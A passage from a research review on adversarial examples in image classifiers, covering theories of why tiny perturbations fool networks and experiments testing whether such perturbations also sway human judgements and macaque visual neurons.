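Most of these experiments did not include an attack. Training on the repainted images made ResNet-50 more resistant to noise and similar distortions, but an attacker chooses the most damaging change rather than a random one. Shape bias may not explain even the improvement on distortions. Burgert and colleagues cite one study suggesting that repainting can help independently of shape bias, and another in which neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well networks generalise.

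Subramanian and colleagues attacked the networks using PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, which lets each pixel change by up to about 25 brightness steps. Across all 76 networks, the width of the band did not predict accuracy under attack. This is weak evidence that width is irrelevant, because most networks without adversarial training do so badly at such a large budget that their accuracy varies little.

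Among versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training, the width, centre and sensitivity of the band together explained 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack. With only about ten networks, though, three unrelated numbers would explain about a third of the variation by chance. More adversarial training made the networks more robust, but it also made their bands wider, and so less like the human one. Subramanian and colleagues still suggest that narrowing the band might help. That remains possible, because adversarial training also changes much else about the networks.

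The strongest evidence comes from another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, which changed the training pictures and then measured robustness. They took a network that had already undergone adversarial training and built a new version of each training picture. The program started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the robust network's second-to-last layer responded as it did to the original:

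minimise ‖g(x_new) − g(x)‖₂,

where g(x) is the list of responses in that layer. Anything the robust network ignored stayed as it was in the unrelated picture, and so no longer predicted the label. A new network, trained on these pictures in the ordinary way, was accurate on normal photographs and also kept a good part of its accuracy under attack. When the team built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

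This intervention shows that the contents of the training pictures can make a network vulnerable, even when the training method stays the same. It doesn't show what the harmful contents look like, because the robust network determined what was kept and may have discarded texture, fine detail and other things together. The result is also somewhat circular, since non-robust features predict vulnerability well partly because Ilyas and colleagues define them as the features that an attack can exploit. Texture and spatial frequency can be measured without running an attack, but so far they predict vulnerability poorly.

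## Mathematical explanations of why tiny changes suffice

The patterns that networks use and people ignore may explain what a perturbation changes, but they don't explain why such a small change is enough. An algorithm can reverse a network's confident answer by changing each pixel by a few brightness steps, while random changes of the same size almost never reverse it. There are several theories about why, each with its own assumptions, and some of these assumptions fit photographs badly.

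### Many small pushes

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that tiny changes suffice because deep networks are close to linear. Many researchers had guessed after the 2013 report that the networks were wildly nonlinear, with pockets of error scattered between ordinary images. But engineers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train, so the networks behave much like the weighted sum described earlier, in which many tiny changes add up. The explanation holds only if the network has many inputs and its response stays roughly linear for changes within the budget.

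The theory correctly predicts that very simple models fail too, as the one-layer digit classifier did. It also explains why training on random noise helps so little. Training the deeper digit network on random changes of the same size cut its error rate under the fast gradient sign method only from 89.4% to 86.2%, compared with 17.9% after training on computed perturbations.

But Salvatore and colleagues point out that many short steps work better than one long step, which wouldn't happen if networks were truly linear. The number of pixels can't be the whole cause either. If someone enlarges an image of a digit by replacing each pixel with a block of four identical ones, an attacker has four times as many values to change. But the weights in a weighted sum need to be only a quarter as large to give the same scores as before, so changing every pixel by the same small amount has the same total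 effect. Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why training makes a network so sensitive to them.

### Errors under random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a less surprising weakness, which is that networks mislabel some noisy photographs. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near a photograph, and that the noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. If noise causes errors at a rate μ, the distance to the boundary is therefore

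d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share μ of the curve below it. For an error rate of 1% this is −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 (about 25 brightness steps) implies an error at an L2 distance of 0.23. The noise itself moves a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, by about 0.1 × √3072 = 5.5, because all the sideways movement counts too. The nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. For the 150,528 values of the dog photograph, it would be about 167 times closer.

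To test this on real networks, the team found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time on each test image, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most results were close to the formula's predictions. The largest exception was an adversarially trained network, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

The fit is looser for single images. One network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found a different error, "indri", at only 0.024. If the boundary were flat there too, the network would label about 38% of the noisy copies "indri", so either noise causes many errors on this image or the boundary bends near that error.

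Errors under noise don't guarantee an error near the original photograph. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all noise with σ = 0.1 has a length between 5.3 and 5.8. A classifier that failed only on changes longer than 5.71 would still err on 1% of noisy copies, yet its nearest error would be 5.71 away from the photograph. Mathematicians have proved that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. The evidence that errors also lie close to clean photographs comes from the networks that Ford's team tested, not from this proof.

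The theory predicts that a network with a flat boundary can withstand every change up to an L2 size of 0.5 only if it fails on no more than about 3 in 10 million noisy copies of an image (σ = 0.1). In Ford's tests, adversarial training reduced errors under noise, and measuring these errors could distinguish defences that work from those that merely hide the gradient.

### When nearly every point is close to an error

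A related argument covers all the inputs a classifier might receive, not just noisy copies of one picture. It uses a property of many high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure, which means that any region holding a fair share of the points lies close to nearly all the other points.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied that relationship with an invented task. A network had to classify points in 500 dimensions as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The team then searched for errors by moving points along their own sphere, so that the correct answer could not change. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error they found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000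 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A small change can cause an error because a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions is usually only about 1/√n above or below the equator, whichever direction is north. For n = 500, that is 0.045. If a classifier's errors fill a cap around the north pole that contains 1% of the sphere, the cap starts 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10 above the equator, so an average point is only about 0.1 from an error. Any other error region of the same size is at least as close on average, so this limit applies to every classifier. Even with an error rate of one in ten million, the average distance could be only about 0.23 at most.

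The limit disappears if the classifier makes no errors. Gilmer's team also trained a simpler network whose formula can describe two spheres exactly. With unlimited data, it found a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it made no errors in 20 million tests, but 325 of the 500 numbers that set the shape of its boundary were wrong. These mistakes average out for a typical point, but an attacker can pick the directions where they are worst. When the team started this network at a perfect solution and kept training, adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps, although the average loss was still falling.

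Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that applies even to classifiers that make no errors on real images. Imagine the cube of all possible images, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and a class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified or within L2 distance ε of an image with another label, with a probability of at least

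1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest density of the class in the cube. If the class is spread evenly over all possible images, U equals 1, and ε = 2 gives a probability above 99.9999%. For the dog photograph, this is a change of about 1.3 brightness steps per value.

Photographs of dogs are far from evenly spread, though. If a class used only half the range of each pixel value, its density would be at least 2³⁰⁷² for CIFAR-10 images, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 26, or 120 brightness steps per value. Real classes are much more confined. The theorem also gives no guarantee for the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, even when U is 1.

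Shafahi and colleagues concluded that how widely a class of images is spread matters more to robustness than its number of dimensions. They enlarged handwritten digits by repeating pixels and proved that this leaves the limit on robustness unchanged if the L2 budget grows in proportion to the image. Ordinary networks were still easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which they attributed to weak training. They then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values each with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Networks were much easier to fool on the photographs, with or without adversarial training.

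Enlarging an image by repeating pixels adds no detail, so Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, instead shrank high-resolution photographs to a range of sizes, with more detail in the larger versions. As resolution increased, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the possible images. This takes the data further from the theorems' assumptions, so robust classifiers might exist in principle. Yet attacks became easier on both ordinary and hardened networks. The team leaves open whether the cause is the way geometry and data combine or the design of the networks.

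*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) extends this kind of geometric argument to networks with random weights, so a network's design can matter before it has learned anything. The range of inputs an attacker can use also matters. In *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022), Kindermans and Staats restricted attacks on a controlled visual task to images that the task could have produced, and 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. Most of the rest lay near the true boundary between classes, where people also found the images hard. Gilmer's errors lay on the spheres themselves, so his task may be a poor guide to where most errors on images lie. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, the sphere result is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

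### Features that share directions

A more recent theory looks inside the network. Researchers often describe a layer's activations as a sum of features, such as fur or wheels, each with its own direction. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. Most features are absent from any one picture, however, so the network can store more of them by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it has a price. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, and each direction has length 1, a later layer that looks for feature j receives

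aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all the other features.

Suppose feature j overlaps with 100 others by 0.05 each, half positively and half negatively. If an ordinary picture contains five of these at full strength, their contributions partly cancel and typically shift the reading of feature j by about 0.11. An attacker can change all 100 by just 0.1 each, choosing the signs so that the contributions add up, and shift the reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

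*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed, but expressed hesitation about extending this result to real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then recover them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Vulnerability also depended on how the features' directions were arranged, and dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

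Gorton and Lewis have only indirect evidence from full-sized networks, because nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in them. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time, on versions of the image classifier ResNet18. The autoencoders worked better on more robust versions, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last group of layers, PGD perturbations also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean photographs did. Both results fit the theory, but adversarial training might make activations easier to rebuild for some other reason. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also separates the observed pattern from the proposed explanation.

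*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used the theory to predict particular attacks. In small linear networks, the directions of PGD perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between feature directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). This result is weaker than it looks, because the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows the gradient in any linear network.

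Their other experiments are better evidence. When the middle layer had one dimension per class, so that no directions had to overlap, 1,000 attacks found no adversarial examples. The theory also offers an explanation for why perturbations transfer between networks. Features that often occur together tend to avoid overlapping, so separately trained networks tend to develop the same arrangement of features when the data are strongly correlated. Perturbations transferred 5% of the time between networks trained on uncorrelated data and 98% of the time when correlations fixed the arrangement.

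Stevinson and colleagues then gave vision transformers a narrow layer just before the output. With two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Networks without a narrow layer also showed the effect when a common training penalty on large weights was strong enough to compress their activations into a few dimensions. But the transformer with the two-dimensional layer classified only 59% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 89% for the one with ten dimensions. The team claims that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but does not claim that it is necessary.

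### All the images a network would call a cat

Salvatore and colleagues ask how large a region of image space a network assigns to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

{x in [0,1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9},

which is every possible image of D pixel values to which the network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. Nobody can list these images, so the team collects samples. Each search begins with pure noise, in which every value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The program follows the gradient that raises the network's confidence in "cat", clips the values to the valid range, and stops at the first image to pass 90%.

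They then measure dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their main directions:

(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²).

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4. The second measure estimates how many independent ways there are to move within the set by comparing each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In 20 dimensions it is only about 3.5% farther, and in 500 dimensions about 0.14%. For the networks, this measure gives only a lower bound, because the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension.

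| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, photographs | Neighbour measure, network | Neighbour measure, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 | about 150 | about 24 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

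For CLIP, the team required a high similarity score between image and caption instead of 90% confidence. A caption of random letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", so the dimension depends little on what bedrooms look like.

The proposed link to adversarial examples is that a set with more dimensions fills more of the space and so lies closer to any given image. The team illustrates this with a toy model in which the set is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random image is about

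(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is a kind of average radius, the square root of the mean squared radius. The first term arises because two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in expected squared distance, and a point can't close that gap in the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The second term is how far the point lies outside the ellipsoid in the remaining directions.

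In the team's simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. For the simulation's radii, which ranged from 6 to 30, the formula gives a final squared distance nearer 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Both results are too large to explain invisible changes. A squared distance of 50 corresponds to changing each pixel value by about 33 brightness steps, while changing each by 8 steps gives a squared distance of only 3. The toy model shows that distance should shrink as the ellipsoid's dimension grows, but there must be further reasons why real networks are so close to their mistakes.

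The team tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from a standard one with a robust accuracy of 0% to hardened ones above 70%. More robust networks did have lower-dimensional sets, and the searches covered a greater distance to reach them. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and close to zero for the highest. Both trends also appeared on ImageNet. Most samples looked like noise to people, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable. The recognisable samples from one network with a robust accuracy of 71% were a horse, a dog and a deer, from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

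### What the dimension measures

The first figure in the table depends strongly on where the search starts. A small change to a noise image is enough to make a standard network classify it as a cat, so the samples are still mostly the original noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly what the team measured. If the program had started from photographs and changed them equally little, its samples would probably have had a participation ratio close to that of photographs, even though they came from the same set.

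The result still shows that a standard network's "cat" images lie close to almost any noise image, which is the part of the argument that matters most for attacks. Searches that started from photographs of other classes found slightly shorter distances. Dimension and distance are not independent evidence, because a search that travels farther replaces more of the original noise, and this alone could lower the measured dimension.

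The comparison with people has a different problem, because the figure of 10 to 20 describes only photographs, and people also recognise cats in drawings, in negatives and behind grain. If someone adds faint independent noise to every pixel of a cat photograph, people still see a cat, and the resulting images can vary in all 3,072 directions. The participation ratio would barely change, because the noise adds so little variance. People's set of cat images therefore has full dimension too, but extends only a short way in most directions. Networks very likely still accept far more images than people do, as their noise-like "cats" suggest, but nobody has measured the human set in the same way, by changing noise until a person sees a cat.

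The trends across networks are also only correlations. Adversarial training could separately make networks robust and shrink the sets, without the smaller sets causing the robustness. Confidence could also explain the trends. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs that they label correctly, so requiring 90% confidence restricts the search to unusually extreme images. Standard networks routinely exceed that threshold. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% had participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, so a network can gain considerable robustness while some of its sets remain nearly full-dimensional. A more direct test would be to train networks to have smaller sets, without showing them attacks, and see whether they become robust.

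### Rival theories or different levels

Most of these theories can be true together, because they describe different things.

| Theory | What it describes | What should make a network harder to fool |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | How the score changes near one photograph | A response that bends within the budget |
| Noise errors | The distance from a photograph to the boundary | Far fewer errors under noise |
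| Concentration | How the data and the errors fill the space | No errors, or tightly confined classes |
| Superposition | Directions inside the network | Fewer features per dimension |
| Perceptual manifolds | Every image that gets a label | Smaller, lower-dimensional sets |

The first two explanations are nearly the same, since a linear score produces a flat boundary. Superposition can explain which directions the score is most sensitive to, and a network that is this sensitive around every image will also have huge perceptual manifolds. Salvatore and colleagues call the high dimension of these manifolds the origin of adversarial examples, but in that case it would describe the vulnerability rather than cause it.

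The explanations disagree about what it would take to make networks robust. If concentration sets the limit for photographs, no redesign of the network can remove it. The evidence that photographs are tightly confined makes it unlikely that concentration sets the limit, though it doesn't show that robust networks are easy to find. Superposition also conflicts with part of Ilyas and colleagues' account of predictive features that people can't see. They treat fragility as a property of the pattern in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it. Researchers could test this by training networks of different widths on the same photographs and checking that the wider ones store fewer features per dimension. The wider networks should be harder to fool if the superposition theory is right, but the extra width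 should make little difference if fragility belongs to the patterns themselves.

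## Perturbed images shown to people and to visual cortex

An adversarial perturbation could push people slightly towards answering "ostrich" even if they still see a dog in the altered photograph. Most accounts assume that people are immune, usually because they still see the dog, but this shows only that the perturbation doesn't outweigh everything else in the picture. Some of the theories in the last section imply that any classifier that makes mistakes, human or not, is vulnerable to some small change, though not necessarily to one computed on a network. To detect a weak effect, researchers have to reduce the dog's influence on the answer or leave "dog" out of the options.

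### A glance at a perturbed cat

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, reduced that influence by showing each picture for only 63 to 71 milliseconds. They then showed a burst of black-and-white noise to limit further processing. Thirty-eight people pressed one of two buttons to report what they had seen, choosing between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

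The team could not run backpropagation through a person, so they computed each perturbation on ten networks at once and relied on it transferring to people. A change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one. They also added a first layer to the networks that blurs the picture more towards its edges, as the eye does, so that the attack would not depend on detail that people can't see. The perturbations had a size of 32 brightness steps, which is enough to be visible, but people who look for longer generally still give the original label.

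As a control, the team flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This keeps the amount and texture of the change but breaks its match with the picture. On two networks not used to compute the perturbations, the original perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed the answer for fewer than 1.5% of images.

People also made more mistakes with the real perturbations than with the flipped ones. Each person worked on up to three of the category pairs, and accuracy was lower with the real perturbations in 61 of the 91 combinations of person and category pair.

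In another condition, neither available label was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to label it a cat or a dog. They chose the targeted label more than half the time for all three pairs of labels, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to recognise. The bias was reliable in quick answers but not in slow ones.

### Guessing what a machine saw

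In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had labelled some strange pictures and asked them to guess its labels. Most of the experiments used "fooling images", patterns that an algorithm evolves until a network confidently recognises an object in them. For example, AlexNet labelled one round golden blob a bagel. When people chose between the network's label for a pattern and a label taken from another pattern, they picked the network's label 74% of the time.

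Participants also did better than chance when the alternative was the network's second choice ("pretzel" for the bagel), and when they had to choose from all 48 labels. In another test, they saw handwritten digits that an attack had altered and chose which wrong label the network had assigned.

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) recalculated their results as the average share of pictures on which people and the network agreed.

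| Task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| All 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |

The two measures differ most in the third row. Someone guessing at random would match the network on one of the 48 pictures on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it at least twice, and half of those who matched it once, as agreeing with it. A guesser has a (47/48)⁴⁸ = 36% chance of no matches and a 37% chance of exactly one. That leaves a 26% chance of two or more, and adding half of the 37% means that about 45% of guessers would count as agreeing with the network. All 335 people who took the two versions of this test matched the network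 on fewer than half of the pictures.

An average of 10% is still five times the rate expected from guessing. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colour and rough shape to rule out unlikely labels. They gave ten of the patterns three rival labels each, chosen to share the pattern's obvious features. For a pattern with a glowing orange curve, which the network called a volcano, the rivals were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, just above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the rivals were random.

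The choice of pattern mattered just as much. For each of the same ten labels, Dujmović and colleagues compared the evolved pattern that looked most like the object with the one that looked least like it. Agreement was well above chance for the most similar patterns and below chance for the least similar.

The team chose tempting rival labels by eye, so 28.5% is closer to a worst case than to a typical result. But the network had those rivals among its 1,000 options and still gave its label a probability above 99%, whereas people could only narrow the pattern down to a group of similar-looking things. Both papers mainly use images that look like nothing in particular or are conspicuously altered, so they are weak evidence about faint perturbations of ordinary photographs.

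### Two versions of one omelette

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested fainter perturbations. Their Experiment 1 is the 2018 experiment reported again, so the two papers are not independent evidence for its result. Across the three category pairs, people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) with the real perturbations than with the flipped ones.

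The team points out that a change of 32 steps may simply hide important details, and that the flipped version may hide less important ones. When 50 people sorted cats and dogs without a time limit, they got 13.5% wrong with the real perturbations and 8.9% wrong with the flipped ones. Hiding details may therefore explain some of the original effect.

Experiments 2 to 4 used perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, computed on six networks. People saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. The bias in the table is the percentage of choices in the networks' direction minus 50, averaged over the four perturbation sizes.

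| Experiment | People | One copy | Other copy | Bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat, pushed towards "cat" | The same cat, pushed away from "cat" | 3 to 5 |
| 3 | 396 | Another object, pushed towards "cat" | The same, with the perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 |
| 4 | 389 | Another object, pushed towards "cat" | The same, pushed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 |

The question in Experiment 2 is a natural one, but one copy could look more like a cat just because it is sharper. Experiment 3 compares a perturbation with its mirror image, which is exactly the same size. The real perturbation was still more noticeable, although a control experiment indicated that people weren't choosing on that basis.

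The result of Experiment 4 is the hardest to dismiss. People saw the same kind of pair with two different questions, such as which copy looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck. Someone who always preferred the sharper or stranger copy would choose it both times, so the bias would cancel. People's choices shifted with the question, in the direction the networks predicted. However, people may interpret the task in different ways, because neither copy looks like a cat if the photograph shows, for example, an omelette.

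The bias grew with the budget, but it was already reliable at 2 steps, where people in Experiment 4 chose the predicted copy 52% of the time.

### Why a forced choice finds such a small effect

Suppose that each look at a picture gives a noisy impression of how cat-like it is, with a standard deviation of 1. Both copies show the same omelette, so its contribution is equal on both sides and drops out of the comparison. Only the difference made by the perturbations, d, remains. The difference between two noisy impressions has a standard deviation of √2, so the chance of choosing the predicted copy is

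Φ(d/√2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A result of 52% implies that d is about 0.07.

The same shift would be almost impossible to detect if people labelled one picture at a time. Suppose a clear photograph of a dog lies 3 standard deviations on the dog side of the line between "dog" and "cat". Noise alone causes about 135 errors in 100,000 looks. A shift of 0.07 standard deviations towards "cat" raises this to about 170, which adds roughly one error in every 3,000 looks.

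The number of trials also helps. Each participant made 96 choices, excluding attention checks, so Experiment 4 collected about 37,000 choices. If a quarter of these used the smallest budget, chance alone would typically shift their average by only half a percentage point.

People had to choose one of the copies, so a faint hunch would be enough to produce a bias of 2 points, even if nobody saw a cat. They knew that the researchers would compare their answers with a machine's, which may have encouraged them to look for odd clues. They made relatively few errors when they labelled single pictures, even at 16 steps, so everyday recognition could be almost completely stable despite the bias.

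The result is evidence against the claim that people are entirely insensitive to these patterns, a claim that the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues did not test. Veerabadran and colleagues also worry that a weak influence on each viewer could matter across a whole population, for example if it made a politician look more trustworthy. They tested only objects and animals, so it is unknown whether the patterns would also affect how trustworthy a face looks.

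The networks were far more sensitive. At 2 steps, a network not used to compute the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time.

### Perturbations that follow outlines

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from convolutional networks and vision transformers. Both groups of networks had learned from the same pictures and were about equally accurate on ImageNet. In Experiment 5, 396 people saw two versions of the same photograph, one with each kind of perturbation, both pushed towards the same label at 16 steps. They picked the transformers' version as the better example of that label 60% to 63% of the time.

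The transformers relied on shape slightly more, with a shape bias of 47% compared with 42%. Their perturbations also contained more edges, often along the outlines of objects in the photograph. The team concludes that reliance on shape brings a network's responses closer to people's.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. People's preference for one image of a pair correlated only weakly with the difference in edges (0.16), and the two kinds of network differ in more than their use of shape. In a version of Experiment 4 that tested each kind separately, people made the predicted choice 51.5% of the time for the convolutional networks and 52.5% for the transformers, which was not a reliable difference. There is better evidence that both kinds biased people's choices. The team takes this as a sign that people and networks respond to the same subtle regularities in natural images, whatever the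 network's design.

### Changing the category that people report

Ordinary networks may be poor guides to what affects people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared such networks with ones hardened by adversarial training. They used PGD with each network to alter photographs of animals. Then 119 people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab.

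The main limit on the image changes was an L2 size of 30, which allows a typical change of about 20 brightness steps in every pixel value. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 on the same measure. People's answers hardly changed when an ordinary network guided the changes, but about 90% no longer matched the original animal when the guide was a network hardened against changes with an L2 size of up to 3.

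Perturbations made with the hardened network could also steer people towards a chosen animal, which they picked 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of that animal had no such effect when the pixel changes were held to the same size limit. The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media (55%), so it doesn't depend on a special set of starting pictures. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference in follow-up tests of perturbations that only had to disrupt the original category.

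It is debatable whether these people were fooled. Elsayed's team treated the label that an unhurried viewer gives as the correct one, and so argued that their perturbations had caused real mistakes. By the same standard, an altered picture of a dog becomes a picture of a frog if most unhurried viewers call it a frog. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues is better evidence that a fairly small change can move a picture into another human category than that people misperceive it.

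It also doesn't show that hardened networks classify as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, point out that perturbations can carry over from networks to people even when the two agree only partly.

### Face cells and the people who matched them

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), Yuan, Xiao and colleagues recorded from face cells in two macaques as the animals viewed pictures, and showed the same kinds of pictures to people online for 1.5 seconds. They altered human faces towards monkey faces, monkey faces towards human ones, and patterns of noise towards human faces. A program trained on the cells' responses to unaltered pictures classified the cells' activity by picture category.

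Perturbations computed on 14 ordinary networks had almost no effect on the cells and little on people, even at the largest size, a typical change of 28 brightness steps. With noise patterns pushed towards "human face", the cells' activity indicated a face 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for unaltered noise. (This test could easily have missed a bias in people as small as the one that Veerabadran's team found.)

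The researchers had more success with a network fitted to the responses of 22 face cells. With its largest alterations, the cells responded to human faces as if they were monkey faces 19% of the time, and people called the altered faces monkeys 64% of the time. The pictures that worked on the cells also tended to work on people, about as consistently as the noise in the data allowed.

The table shows the typical change needed for half of the alterations to succeed. The figures for people are from the method that worked best on them, and the figures for networks are from perturbations made for networks. Yuan and colleagues reported the averages of the squared changes, so the table gives their square roots, which are in brightness steps.

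| Alteration | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 27 | 1.4 |
| Monkey face to human face | 23 | 2.1 |
| Noise to human face | 8 | 73 |

The networks' thresholds in the first two rows are 11 to 19 times lower than people's in brightness steps, or more than 100 times lower in squared terms. Yuan and colleagues say the ratio probably exaggerates the difference, because optimising an image against a network is much easier than optimising one against a person.

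The third row shows the opposite pattern, though the figure for people is an estimate that falls below the range tested. People readily see faces in things, and they had been instructed to decide whether each picture was a face. The networks had a harder test because they had to rank "human face" above 1,000 other labels.

### Steering neurons with pictures

Single neurons can be more sensitive than these results suggest. According to Gaziv and colleagues, Guo and colleagues reported in 2022 that tiny image changes found using hardened networks caused unexpectedly strong responses at sites in the macaque visual system. The sites were about as sensitive as single units in the corresponding layers of those networks.

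In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues used this sensitivity to control activity in the inferotemporal cortex. On the first day, they recorded how about ten sites in a monkey's cortex responded to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted a hardened network to these responses. They then used it to alter new photographs, aiming to make a chosen site respond more strongly while keeping the other sites' responses the same. On the second day, they showed the monkey the original and altered photographs.

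The method worked in three monkeys. One site normally produced 54 to 294 electrical spikes per second, depending on the photograph, but averaged 514 for the altered versions. When the team tried to raise activity at several sites together, it moved about 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, roughly two and a half times as far as in unintended directions. The team also reproduced the letters "MIT" as a pattern of activity, one column at a time.

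The team had to compute the alterations separately for each photograph. When they searched for one pattern that would work on every photograph, as universal perturbations do with networks, their model predicted that it would have no overall effect.

Prince and colleagues (2026) found that hardened networks give stronger control over neurons than ordinary ones do, according to Reznik and colleagues.

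These results don't show that the monkeys saw anything different. The researchers did not test perception, though the altered photographs looked almost unchanged to them. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many states of the inferotemporal cortex may correspond to roughly the same experience. The team controlled only about ten sites in a region with about 10 million neurons. If perception stays the same, later stages may not respond to such changes, or activity in the rest of the region may outweigh them.

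### No one has a person's gradient

Researchers can attack a network directly by computing its gradient. They can't compute a person's gradient, so all the computed perturbations in this section came from a substitute, either a network or a model fitted to neurons. This makes people look more robust than they are, because transferred attacks are generally weaker than direct ones, as the results for Mądry's network showed.

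The choice of substitute network also has a large effect. With an L2 budget of 30, people seemed almost immune to changes computed with an ordinary network, but changes computed with a hardened network altered about 90% of their answers. A better model of human vision might find smaller changes that work. Measured human robustness is therefore an upper limit, as is a network's accuracy under any particular attack.

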